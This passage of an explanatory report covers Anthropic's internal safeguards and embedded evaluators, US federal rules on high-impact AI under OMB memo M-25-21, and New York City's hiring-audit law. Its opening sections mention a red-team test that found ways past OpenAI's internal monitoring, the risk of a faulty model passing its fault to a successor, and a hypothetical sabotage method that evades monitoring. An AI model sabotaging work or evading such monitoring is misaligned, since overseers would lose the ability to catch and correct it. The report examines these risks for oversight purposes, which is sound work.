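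Such monitoring has weaknesses. In October 2026 METR published the results of a test of OpenAI's internal monitoring. One METR employee and one from Redwood Research, another safety organisation, spent three weeks looking for ways past it and found several new vulnerabilities. The test did not cover Anthropic's monitoring, but it is a good reason not to rely on monitoring alone.

The 14-day wait addresses the narrower danger that a faulty model helps to build its successor and passes the fault on, or speeds up progress until people can no longer follow it. Lotz reports that the wait applies to each model that "advances the frontier". SecureBio took 18 days, longer than the whole wait, to test GPT-6.2 Astra for biological risks alone. According to Gangwar, Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, which is more than four times Anthropic's own wait. Anthropic calls the arrangement experimental,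 and a short trial may show which parts of the work the wait harms.

The rule also depends on a declaration of use, this time from employees. An engineer who asks the new model to design a better training method is clearly doing the research that the wait forbids, but a request to fix a fault in the training program is harder to classify. If the company lets engineers classify their own requests, it will have the same trouble Meta had with product teams describing their own projects. It would be safer to block the model from the research teams' systems for the two weeks, whatever the stated purpose.

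Longer delays to public release could make the internal problem worse. *Beware delaying public deployment*, a blog post, considers a strategy of always keeping a developer's public models well behind its internal ones, to give defenders the largest possible advantage. This would require discipline and cost a lot of money. If the developer then abandoned the strategy, the public would face a sudden jump in capability with little preparation. A long gap also means that fewer outsiders have used the developer's strongest model, so the public knows less about what it can do inside the company.

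### Outside evaluators inside the company

Anthropic has tried to narrow that gap by giving outside evaluators access. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September, Amodei (2026) committed the company to embedded evaluators. Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluators permanent access to the company* that the arrangement was permanent. On 15 October, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that METR's team had begun work with access comparable to an employee's. SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture are also evaluators.

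Six METR employees have Anthropic equipment and desks and can use internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) explains that evaluators in this position can watch a model develop during training, follow decisions about its release, talk to staff, check whether the company keeps its safety commitments, and report incidents. An outside tester who gets a nearly finished model for two weeks can do very little of this.

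*Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that METR may publish its conclusions and that Anthropic cannot veto them. EconoTimes adds that Anthropic can require METR to redact certain sensitive findings. These terms can be compatible. For example, if METR found that the company's monitoring missed one method of sabotage, Anthropic could reasonably have the method removed, since somebody might copy it, while METR still told the public that the monitoring had failed a test. The arrangement would be much weaker if redactions removed the evidence and left only a mild conclusion. METR could guard against this by stating in each report whether the missing passages would change a reader's view.

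METR had already reviewed parts of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report. It published its review of the misalignment section on 20 October and of the automated research section on 5 November. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) discusses METR's doubts about the methods behind Anthropic's risk reports, so the reviewers do not simply approve what they are shown. But reviews published two or three months after a report are too late to influence any release based on it. People already working on site should be able to object sooner.

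An objection from the evaluators would still not stop a release, because Anthropic makes the final decision and says that the safety of its models remains its own responsibility. The evaluators' power comes from what they can tell the public, and that power is considerable if Anthropic expects people to believe them.

The funding arrangement could weaken that belief. Anthropic says evaluators should not hold shares in the company they assess, but it is paying Accenture, and the two companies each expect to invest at least $1 billion in this kind of evaluation over five years. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that Anthropic itself said pooled or government funding would be better. Anthropic is right, because an evaluator that depends on one client for a growing business has a reason to please that client. There are also no agreed standards yet for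 what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report it. Irene Solaiman, policy chief at the AI platform Hugging Face, which is in early talks with Anthropic about evaluation, said expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access.

### The criticism that Anthropic can loosen its own rules

Anthropic removed its own promise to pause, and it could also remove any rule in the current policy. Outsiders therefore have to judge the company largely by its conduct. Mowshowitz finds that conduct inconsistent. He credits Anthropic with making substantial sacrifices to do good things, but calls other decisions "deeply disappointing".

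Amodei answered critics of Anthropic in October. He cited the months it held Mythos back and its refusal to sell to companies under Chinese control as evidence that it makes real sacrifices for safety. In his November essay he makes the broader argument, which he calls the "Race to the Top". He believes that if Anthropic is successful and careful, competitors will copy its precautions to attract the same staff and customers. He tells new recruits to let the companies they turned down know which safety practice persuaded them to choose Anthropic.

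In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) agrees that this can influence other companies. But he considers Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate" and points out that its success also encourages competitors to race towards superintelligence. Amodei admits that leading the industry accelerates it and that the strategy would still work to some extent from second place, which weakens the case for staying in front.

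The delays of 2026 count in Anthropic's favour because they all came after it had dropped its promise to pause, which shows it was willing to wait without being required to. But nobody outside the company could have insisted on them. A firm promise is most valuable when keeping it would be very expensive, and Anthropic dropped its promise before facing a public test of that kind. It also now has shareholders who paid $81 billion for their shares and may be less patient with a six-month delay than a six-week one.

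In June, Amodei proposed legislation to regulate frontier models like aircraft, with a power to block or reverse their release if they fail to meet high safety standards. In November, ABC News reports, he went further and called for a block on training or releasing models above set levels of capability unless their safety and security had improved to match. This proposal is close to the promise Anthropic removed from its policy in February, but it would also bind Anthropic's competitors. He suggested that a federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, could decide when a pause was warranted.

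## The US federal government's rules for its own AI

In April 2025 the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), the White House office that supervises federal agencies, issued memorandum M-25-21. It requires agencies to test and assess their riskiest uses of AI, and it gave them until 3 April 2026 to comply or stop those uses.

According to Just Security, M-25-21 replaced M-24-10, a 2024 document that required agencies to report AI that affected people's rights or safety, apply minimum safeguards from December 2024 and stop any use that could not comply. OMB does not seem to have amended M-25-21 since. In December 2025 it issued a separate memorandum against ideological bias in language models (GovExec, 2025). Other parts of the government were still basing new policies on M-25-21 in August and September 2026.

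M-25-21 does not cover national security systems, and intelligence agencies do not have to apply its safeguards.

### What makes a use high-impact

OMB calls AI high-impact when its output "serves as a principal basis for decisions or actions" with a legal, material, binding or significant effect on rights or safety. This includes effects on civil liberties, health, critical infrastructure, and access to housing, credit, jobs or government services. A use can be high-impact even if a person checks the output.

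OMB also presumes that 15 categories of use are high-impact. They include diagnosing patients, identifying criminal suspects, deciding claims for benefits and screening applicants for federal jobs, according to AGORA's online copy of *Memo 25-21* (2025). An agency can rebut the presumption in writing if the AI's output is not a principal basis for the decision.

The label therefore depends on the use, and one model can have both everyday and high-impact uses. Suppose a benefits office uses a language model to draft appointment reminders. OMB's *Guidance on 2025 Agency Artificial Intelligence Reporting* (2025) lists first drafts of documents among the everyday uses that agencies can report together. If the office also asks the model which claimants no longer qualify for payments, and mostly follows its answers, that use is high-impact and needs the full set of safeguards.

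Some cases are harder to classify. The model might draft a letter refusing a claim and give the wrong deadline for an appeal, which could cost the claimant a lot of money. But an official would have decided the claim before the model wrote the letter, so the office could well treat this use as ordinary.

Agencies must list their AI uses in a public inventory every year. OMB defines each entry as a "specific scenario", and the agency must state the problem the AI is meant to solve, the expected benefits and the system's outputs. An entry is close to a scenario attestation. It also resembles a record in Microsoft's asset registry, except that the public can read most inventory entries.

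### Safeguards before and during use

Before an agency deploys high-impact AI, it must test the system in a way that reflects the results it expects in real use. If the supplier will not share the model, the agency can send the model questions and study the answers. It can also give the supplier test data and get the results back, though this means the supplier tests its own product.

The agency must also complete an impact assessment that covers the intended purpose, data quality, the likely effects on privacy and civil rights, the costs, and a schedule for reassessment. Someone in the agency who did not help develop the system has to review it, and an official has to sign to accept the risk.

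The official must see the reviewer's comments before signing, but may approve the system over the reviewer's objections. OMB encourages agencies to choose an official who is accountable for the programme's results. That person will know the programme well, but may also be counting on the software to clear a backlog. Srivastava's rules would give the decision to someone other than that official.

Once the system is in use, the agency must:

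- monitor it for errors, harm, and changes in the software or in how people use it;
- train the staff who operate it;
- keep suitable human oversight and, where practicable, a fail-safe that limits serious harm;
- give people affected by a decision a timely human review and a chance to appeal, where appropriate;
- let users and the public comment on it, where appropriate.

The qualifications are partly sensible, because an automatic safety shut-off cannot wait for a person to approve it. They also let each agency decide what is practicable.

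Pilots are exempt from these requirements if they are limited in scale and duration and the agency's chief AI officer certifies them. People should be able to opt out where possible. OMB sets no limit on how many people a pilot can involve or how many months it can last, so agencies have considerable room to decide what counts as one.

### Chief AI officers and waivers

Every agency must have a chief AI officer, who maintains the inventory, oversees compliance and can overrule a colleague's decision that a use is not high-impact. The officer also has to promote AI, and the White House's *AI Memo Fact Sheet* (2025) calls these officers "change agents and AI advocates". These duties conflict in much the same way as those of Microsoft's vice presidents, who answer for both compliance and shipping dates.

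Only the chief AI officer can waive a safeguard for a particular system, and only after finding in writing that meeting it would increase risk overall or create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations. The officer must report the waiver to OMB within 30 days, publish a summary and certify every year that the waiver is still valid. The annual certification works much like the expiry date that Srivastava recommends.

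Agencies can add their own rules to these. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS), for example, prohibits improper large-scale surveillance with AI. But a directive that took effect in September 2026 lets the DHS chief AI officer waive any requirement, including the prohibitions, as Wilkinson (2026) reports in *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy*. Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, objected that these waivers require no independent review, public notice or expiry date.

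DHS requires waivers to be consistent with law and government-wide policy, so OMB's conditions should still apply when the officer waives one of OMB's safeguards. But the surveillance ban is in DHS's own directive, and OMB's publication requirement covers only waivers of OMB's safeguards, so the public might never learn that DHS had waived the ban. The National Archives is stricter and allows waivers only in "exceptional circumstances", according to the National Law Review.

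### The 2025 inventory

Agencies reported 3,611 uses in the latest inventory, for 2025, according to AI Analytics' *The Federal AI Use Case Inventory*, which tabulates OMB's published file. About 1,040 were fully deployed. The rest were mostly pilots, systems in development and retired systems. The Department of Defense and the intelligence agencies do not take part.

Federal agencies disclosed 69% more AI uses in 2025 than in 2024, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). Some of the growth came from fuller reporting. NASA's count rose from 18 to 425, and the agency told the news site FedScoop that this was mainly because it had begun to include research projects (*Disclosed government AI use increased by 70% in 2025, per OMB*).

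Agencies labelled 445 uses (12%) high-impact, compared with 351 (16.5%) in the equivalent categories in 2024. They also put 110 other uses in a new group for those that OMB presumes to be high-impact but the agency decided were not.

The inventory also has questions about safeguards. These are the answers for four of them, across all 445 high-impact uses:

| Safeguard | In place | In progress | Not applicable | No answer |
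|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing before deployment | 45 | 82 | 0 | 318 |
| Impact assessment | 37 | 91 | 0 | 317 |
| Independent review | 37 | 90 | 0 | 318 |
| Appeal process | 16 | 78 | 34 | 317 |

Agencies have to answer only for uses they have fully deployed, so the blanks overstate how much required information is missing. A fairer measure, from Brookings, is that more than 85% of the deployed high-impact uses lacked at least some of the required information. This does not prove that the safeguards were missing, since an agency may have tested a system and left the form blank. Agencies also describe their own work, so an agency may have ticked a box after a very weak test.

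### One entry: Mobile Fortify

DHS agents use an app called Mobile Fortify to identify people. The app compares a photograph the agent takes of someone's face, or the person's fingerprints, with government records. FedScoop's *ICE drives AI use case growth within Homeland Security* (2026) reports that DHS listed the app twice in its January 2026 inventory, once for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and once for Customs and Border Protection, and gave May 2025 as the start date.

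Both entries have the high-impact label, as one would expect, because OMB presumes that biometric identification by law enforcement is high-impact. But eight months after agents began using the app, ICE reported that it:

- was still working on the impact assessment and had not yet identified the app's potential impacts;
- had not finished its plans for monitoring errors and violations of privacy;
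- had no adequate fail-safe;
- had no process for people to appeal.

If the app wrongly matched a US citizen to someone with a deportation order, a fail-safe might require agents to check a second form of identification before detaining him. Monitoring would record the mistake, and an appeal would let him correct it. At a hypothetical error rate of one in 1,000, the app would wrongly match 50 people if agents scanned 50,000. Without monitoring, ICE might not know whether the real number was five or 500.

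M-25-21 calls for the impact assessment before deployment, but it also gave agencies a year to document their safeguards. In January, the duty to stop using noncompliant AI was still more than two months away, so ICE could keep using the app while it worked on the assessment. Doing the assessment after deployment defeats much of its purpose.

### The April 2026 deadline

There seems to be no government-wide count of how many uses met the requirements by 3 April. FedScoop asked 28 agencies what they had done and reported mixed results in *AI risk management deadline hits federal agencies. Not all were ready*.

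The Department of Veterans Affairs (VA), which has almost half of all high-impact uses, said it had complied. It answered the safeguard questions for its 90 deployed high-impact uses, which include software that helps doctors review colonoscopies. It also retired four others or moved them back to development. OMB's file shows completed testing for only 45 uses across the government, so it probably does not include the VA's later answers.

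The Department of Labor said it had paused or discontinued every use that did not meet the requirements. NASA said its one high-impact use had proper safeguards, but its inventory showed that nobody had finished the independent review. The Environmental Protection Agency was still using a high-impact system that did not meet every requirement. Under M-25-21, it should have stopped using it or waived the missing safeguards. Five departments, including Justice and DHS, had not published updated inventories.

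FedScoop found hardly any waivers. The Department of Energy had waived the independent review for a document-search tool at Los Alamos National Laboratory, although it did not consider the tool high-impact and so did not need a waiver. Extensions were more common under the 2024 memorandum, when OMB gave 206 uses an extra year, according to BABL AI's *Federal Agencies Double AI Use Cases in 2024*. M-25-21's rules for high-impact AI provide for waivers and pilots but not extensions.

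The small number of waivers does not necessarily indicate good compliance. An agency must defend a waiver publicly and recertify it every year. It can avoid that work by relabelling the use, calling it a pilot or missing the deadline, and M-25-21's section on high-impact AI sets no penalty for being late.

DHS published its updated AI inventory in July, more than three months late, and generally filled in the safeguard answers for its high-impact uses, according to FedScoop's *Homeland Security’s updated AI inventory raises more questions than it answers* (2026). But it moved ICE's licence-plate reader, in operation since September 2025, back to a pilot and deleted all the safeguard answers for it. It also disclosed that ICE had been using a high-impact translation tool since June 2025, though the previous inventory had listed the tool as still in development.

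DHS also retired two of ICE's high-impact systems. Since 2019, one called Hurricane Score had rated how likely people were to disappear while their immigration cases were pending. The other scored job applicants' résumés. We can't tell whether the April deadline influenced either decision. If it led DHS to retire Hurricane Score after seven years of use, that would be one of the rule's clearest successes.

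### Similar uses with different labels

The share of uses that agencies label high-impact varies enormously:

| Agency | Uses reported | High-impact | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Veterans Affairs | 367 | 215 | 59% |
| Justice | 314 | 114 | 36% |
| Homeland Security | 238 | 55 | 23% |
| Energy | 340 | 29 | 9% |
| Health and Human Services | 447 | 2 | Under 1% |
| NASA | 425 | 1 | Under 1% |

Agencies do different work, so their shares should differ. Most of NASA's uses are research. The figure for Health and Human Services (HHS) is harder to explain, since effects on human health are part of OMB's definition. HHS did not answer FedScoop's questions about the figure.

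Agencies have labelled similar uses differently. ICE's résumé tool used OpenAI's GPT-4 to score applicants, and DHS labelled it high-impact. HHS plans to have generative AI read the essays of people applying for nursing scholarships and "do the first cut at scoring". FedScoop's *Fewer than 1% of HHS's AI uses are 'high impact.'* reports that HHS did not even list this use as presumed high-impact. Both tools score people who want something valuable from the government, and a low score could end an applicant's chances. Under HHS's label, the agency does not have to test the tool before using it or offer an appeal.

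In August 2026 the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), which sets hiring policy for the government, advised agencies that AI that helps to evaluate job applicants is generally not high-impact. DHS had taken the opposite view of ICE's tool seven months earlier. OPM reasoned that the AI is not normally a principal basis for a decision if an official independently reviews the data, evaluates the logic and adopts the result, because the official's own review then justifies the decision (Alder, 2026, *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use*). OPM's chief information officer said that "overly cautious" agencies had been treating any use of AI in hiring as high-impact.

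That argument works when the official reviews every case. Suppose the AI ranks 1,000 applicants and an official carefully reads the top 50. The official uses their own judgement to choose among those 50, but nobody reviews the other 950, who are rejected only because of their ranking. By OPM's test, the AI is a principal basis for rejecting them. An agency that considered only the people it hired could easily miss this.

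The test also relies on agencies having enough staff. In October an IT official at the Department of Agriculture called keeping a human in the loop "untenable" because of cuts, according to *Keeping a human in the AI loop is ‘untenable’ due to cuts* (Will, 2026). If officials stop checking an AI's recommendations for lack of time, a use that was rightly exempt becomes high-impact even though the software hasn't changed.

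Sorelle Friedler, a computer scientist who worked on the Biden administration's AI policies, told FedScoop that it can be very hard to tell whether a system is a principal basis for a decision. She thought it would be much easier to ask whether the system is part of the decision-making process at all. Her question would probably produce more consistent labels, but it would also bring in many minor tools, such as a search engine that an official uses to find a claimant's file, and leave agencies less time for the dangerous ones. New York City's hiring law similarly leaves employers to judge whether it covers them.

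The wording of an entry can matter as much as the definition. In 2024 HHS reported a tool that would sort reports about the safety of children who had left its care and recommend which ones staff should read first, and labelled it safety-impacting. A very similar entry in 2025 describes software that extracts facts from the same reports and checks that they are complete. It doesn't mention priorities, and HHS decided that this tool was not high-impact. Outsiders can't tell from the inventory whether HHS dropped the ranking or only the sentence about it. The new label may be right if the ranking is gone, but if it remains, children could be waiting for help because of a system with no required safeguards.

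Some of the lower labels seem justified. The Department of Energy removed the high-impact label from two versions of Microsoft's Copilot at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, which seems reasonable if staff use them for ordinary office work. Brookings also found that individual agencies mostly kept their labels from one year to the next. Among the uses it could match, 175 that agencies had flagged in 2024 were labeled high-impact in 2025, and 32 were not. The 32 included nine law enforcement uses at the Justice Department, some of which help the FBI sort threats. In more than half of the 32 cases, the agency's reason was that the AI was not the principal basis for a decision.

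### What uneven labels lead to

As a result, people's protection depends on which agency they deal with. A veteran can expect the VA to have tested a high-impact AI system and to review a decision made with its help. Someone applying to another agency may have no such protection against a similar system. The Federation of American Scientists warns that smaller agencies may struggle to build safeguards that better-funded ones can afford.

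Uneven labels also distort the compliance figures. If an agency has ten high-impact uses and six meet the requirements, its compliance rate is 60%. It can raise that rate to 100% by relabeling the other four as not high-impact, without making anything safer. An agency that labels its uses carefully can look worse, because critics have more to examine in the VA's long list of high-impact uses than in HHS's list of two.

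OMB anticipated part of this problem by requiring agencies to publish a summary of their reasons whenever they exempt a use that OMB presumes to be high-impact. But Quinn Anex-Ries of the Center for Democracy & Technology complained that HHS's reasons were only two sentences long. In July, Customs and Border Protection exempted an identity tool for travellers without giving any reason, and deleted the answers about safeguards that it had already published. Those answers would have helped outsiders judge whether the exemption was justified.

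Auditors have found weaknesses in the labelling too. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, reported in *Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that DHS did not verify whether it had described each use in its inventory correctly. In September 2026 an inspector general told the Small Business Administration, which backs loans to small companies, to classify its high-impact uses better, according to Bracken's *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game* (2026). The agency had identified no high-impact uses by April. It may have none, but OMB presumes that AI that decides loan applications is high-impact, so the agency should explain why it listed none.

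OMB could measure the inconsistency fairly cheaply by asking officials at ten agencies to label the same 50 anonymous descriptions and seeing where they disagreed. If they disagreed about résumé scoring but agreed about facial recognition, OMB would know which part of the definition to rewrite. An inspector general would still have to check a sample of the real systems, because the officials could all agree on how to label a description that was inaccurate.

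## New York City's audit rule for hiring software

Since 5 July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which prohibits employers from using certain automated hiring tools without a recent independent audit for bias. It was the first law in the world to require such audits of commercial software, according to *Null Compliance* (2024), a study by Lucas Wright and colleagues of how employers responded. Private employers decide for themselves whether the law covers their software, usually without anyone outside the company knowing. Federal agencies also decide for themselves which of their AI uses are high-impact, but they have to publish most of those decisions.

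### What employers must do

The City of New York's *Local Law 144 of 2021* (2021) applies to software that scores, ranks, classifies or recommends job applicants, or employees up for promotion. Before using such a tool, an employer must:

- make sure an independent auditor has tested it for bias within the past year;
- publish a summary of the results and the date it began using the tool;
- tell applicants who live in the city, at least ten business days ahead, that it will use the tool and which qualifications and characteristics the tool will assess.

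The auditor must not have helped to develop, sell or use the tool, and must not work for the employer or the vendor or have a financial interest in either. Such an auditor is close to what Srivastava calls an outside party with no commercial stake, except that the employer or vendor chooses the auditor. The city does not keep a list of approved auditors.

The notice must also explain how to ask for a different selection process, but the employer does not have to offer one. An applicant who objects to the software may have no choice but to withdraw.

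### What the audit calculates

The central figure is the selection rate, the share of a group's applicants whom the tool moves forward. The auditor divides each group's rate by the rate of the most selected group to get an impact ratio. The auditor has to do this for sex, for race or ethnicity, and for the two combined. Suppose a tool screens 200 applicants, with these invented results:

| Group | Applied | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
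|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black men | 50 | 25 | 50% | 1.00 |
| Black women | 50 | 15 | 30% | 0.60 |
| White men | 50 | 15 | 30% | 0.60 |
| White women | 50 | 25 | 50% | 1.00 |

The tool selected 40 of the 100 men and 40 of the 100 women, so the impact ratio for sex is 1.00. The ratio for race is also 1.00. Only the figures that combine sex and race show that the tool selected Black women and white men much less often than the others (30% versus 50%, an impact ratio of 0.60).

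In US discrimination law, a ratio below 0.8 is often a reason to investigate, a rule of thumb known as the four-fifths rule. Local Law 144 sets no minimum. The City of New York tells employers that the law does not require any specific action in response to a bad result, though other laws still prohibit discrimination. One of the city's worked examples is a tool that scores applicants for "culture fit". It gives above-median scores to 12 of 16 Hispanic men but only 3 of 12 Asian women, a ratio of 0.33. Under Local Law 144, an employer could not use the tool without an audit, but could publish that figure and keep using it.

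The culture-fit example uses a second formula, for tools that give scores. The auditor counts how many people in each group score above the median for all applicants. This can miss a serious disparity among the top scorers. If 50 of 100 men and 50 of 100 women score above the median, the impact ratio is 1.00, even if the ten highest scorers are all men and the employer interviews only those ten.

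The audit may also reveal little about a particular employer. Several employers can pool their data, even if they are hiring for different kinds of jobs. Fleischer-Black's *NYC AI Audit Law* compares five early audits, including one published by NBC Universal that covered 4.1 million applications to multiple employers. Pooling makes the figures more stable. The Hartford, an insurer, used about 140 applications for each of two jobs, and according to its audit, the resulting ratios "may be volatile or meaningless". But someone applying to NBC Universal would want to know how the tool treats applicants there, which a pooled average can hide.

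### The employer decides whether the law applies

The law covers a tool only if the employer uses it to "substantially assist or replace" human discretion. The city's rule limits this to cases where the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other criterion, or uses it to overrule conclusions reached in other ways, including by people.

The law applies if an employer choosing whom to interview gives the software's score 40% of the weight, and a recruiter's opinion and a written test 30% each. It no longer applies if the employer weights all three equally and doesn't let the score overrule anything, although the software is the same and could still decide the outcome for many applicants. *Null Compliance* points out that someone could meet the same tool at two companies and have the protection of an audit at only one.

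Like the federal "principal basis" test, this one is hard to apply when a tool ranks more applicants than anyone will review. K.C. Halm, a lawyer, told Fleischer-Black that if a tool leaves only 30 résumés for people to review, the employer has arguably relied solely on the tool to exclude the rest. Another lawyer, Jey Kumarasamy, said that recruiters often will not look at all of the lowest-ranked applications.

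Paul White, who audits companies' employment practices, said several of his clients put their audits aside after the city issued its final rule in April 2023. They reasoned that people were involved enough in their decisions to exempt them. Some may have been right, but an employer that decides it is exempt does not have to file a declaration, give a reason or tell its applicants.

### The search of 391 employers

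In October and November 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 Cornell University students look for audits and notices from 391 employers, as if they were applying for jobs there. The researchers drew the employers at random from a list of mainly companies that had recently hired Cornell graduates, so the results may not apply to shops or warehouses. After an hour of training, the students searched each employer's website and its pages on LinkedIn and Indeed for up to 30 minutes. The researchers checked everything the students found and emailed the employers to ask whether the search had missed anything.

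The study found 18 audit reports and 13 notices. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York City at the time, 14 had published a report and 12 a notice. Only 11 employers in the whole sample had published both.

The students found no audit report for about 95% of the employers, but the researchers explain that this does not show those employers were breaking the law. An employer with no report might not use a hiring tool, or might have decided, correctly or not, that its tool was exempt. It might never have heard of the law, or still be looking for an auditor. It might have commissioned an audit and hidden the result, or posted it where the students did not find it. Employers can also lawfully send notices by email instead of posting them. Only some of these explanations involve a violation, and an outsider cannot tell which is true, a situation the researchers call "null compliance".

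We also don't know how many employers should have published a report. If 20 of the 391 were using tools the law covers, 18 reports would mean 90% had complied. If 200 were using them, the compliance rate would be 9%. Of the 26 employers that replied to the researchers, 23 said the law did not apply to them, but these answers are not enough to establish how many it covered.

Only nine of the 386 published impact ratios were below 0.8, but auditors interviewed for a companion study said that many tools on the market, perhaps most, fall below that level. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to publish it. One employer in New York had taken down a report with low ratios before the search began, though the researchers could not find out why.

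Employers have a good financial reason to hide a bad audit. The fine is at most $500 for a first violation and $1,500 for each later one, and each day of use counts as a separate violation. *Null Compliance* puts the theoretical maximum at $547,500 a year, but a discrimination case can cost much more, and a published ratio of 0.6 would be useful evidence for the plaintiff. Even the published reports left out a fifth of the ratios, which the rule permits when a group makes up less than 2% of the data. Most of the missing figures were for Indigenous groups.

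The law may still have had effects that do not show up in a count of reports. One company told the researchers that it used automated tools elsewhere but not for jobs in New York City. Columbia News Service's *City's Law on AI Hiring Tools Prompts Wary Employers to Step Back* (2024) describes other employers that avoided the tools, although the city had not brought any enforcement action. Whether applicants benefit depends on whether the recruiters who replace the software are less biased, and the law does not require audits of recruiters.

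### How the city checked employers

The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP) enforces the law. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of DCWP's first two years of enforcement. The Comptroller concluded that the system was "ineffective", according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026).

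DCWP relied mainly on complaints and received very few, which is unsurprising because an applicant rejected by an undisclosed tool has no reason to suspect that one was used. The city also asks complainants for the tool's name and type, which the law does not require employers to publish. When the Comptroller's staff made test calls to the city's 311 hotline, 75% of the calls never reached DCWP. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that one caller was told to complain to the employer.

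DCWP had also reviewed the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff examined the same 32 and found at least 17 potential violations, involving the quality of the audits, the independence of the auditors, the data and methods, and how companies had posted the results. Nobody has proved these violations, and several could concern the same company. DCWP probably found far fewer because, when judging possible violations, it didn't use its formal enforcement workbook or consult the city's technology office, though both were available.

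Better reviews of those 32 companies would still have missed the main problem, which is that an employer can wrongly declare itself exempt. DCWP took the names from Cornell and American Civil Liberties Union lists of companies that had published audits, and any such employer would not have been on either list. In the earlier invented example, this would be like rechecking some of the 200 launches that experts had already seen and none of the other 800.

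In its response, DCWP said it had seen no evidence of widespread non-compliance and had relied on complaints because its resources were limited. Its lack of evidence is a weak argument, because it had hardly looked at the employers most likely to be violating the law. DCWP accepted 10 of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It promised to handle complaints properly, consult technical experts, and use interviews and demonstrations of the tools more. But it declined to study why it received so few complaints or to set up a process for finding violations that nobody had complained about.

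Accounts differ on whether DCWP could have done more under the existing law. *Null Compliance* describes the law as giving the department no power to investigate proactively. According to Timko and Schmidt, however, the Comptroller thought that the law allows proactive enforcement and that DCWP rarely used it.

### A new commissioner in 2026

DCWP has since become more ambitious. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the FTC, became commissioner early in 2026 and made algorithmic decision-making one of his first priorities. Mayor Zohran Mamdani has given the department more money and staff, and it has a new research and analytics division. In October, The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* (2026) reported that Levine's AI strategy emphasised enforcing existing laws.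 The City of New York's *Local Law 25 of 2026* (2026) also orders a study of how automated employment tools affect employees.

Extra staff could fix the misrouted complaints and careless reviews fairly quickly. To find employers that have wrongly exempted themselves, DCWP would have to approach companies that have published nothing. It could start by asking a random sample of large employers which tools they use, how much weight they give the results, and how many rejected applications a person reads.

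Wright and colleagues would rather change the law to leave employers less to decide. The law would cover any system that turns applicants' data into a score or ranking, however the employer claims to use it, and would require employers to publish their audits in one central place. Like Friedler's proposal for federal agencies, this would cover some minor tools, but it would be far easier to check whether an employer has software that ranks applicants than how much its recruiters rely on the ranking.

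### How this differs from review inside a company

Outsiders can learn little about compliance in New York because each employer decides whether the law applies to it and doesn't have to record its decision. Meta's product teams have a similar reason to describe their projects as harmless in questionnaires, but Meta can compare their answers with the code, question the engineers and discipline anyone who lied. New York City has no list of the hiring tools in use, and an employer that exempts itself leaves no answers to check. A company's reviewers can also stop a product because of what they find, whereas Local Law 144 requires only that the employer have an audit and publish it.

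The city's law requires covered employers to publish audit results, so students could investigate compliance by spending half an hour on each employer. They could not have investigated Microsoft's or Meta's internal reviews this way. But their findings don't show how often product teams misdescribe their work, because employers and product teams face different consequences for disclosure. An employer that admits it is covered may have to publish evidence that rejected applicants can use in court, while a product team that admits to a risk usually faces only a longer review.
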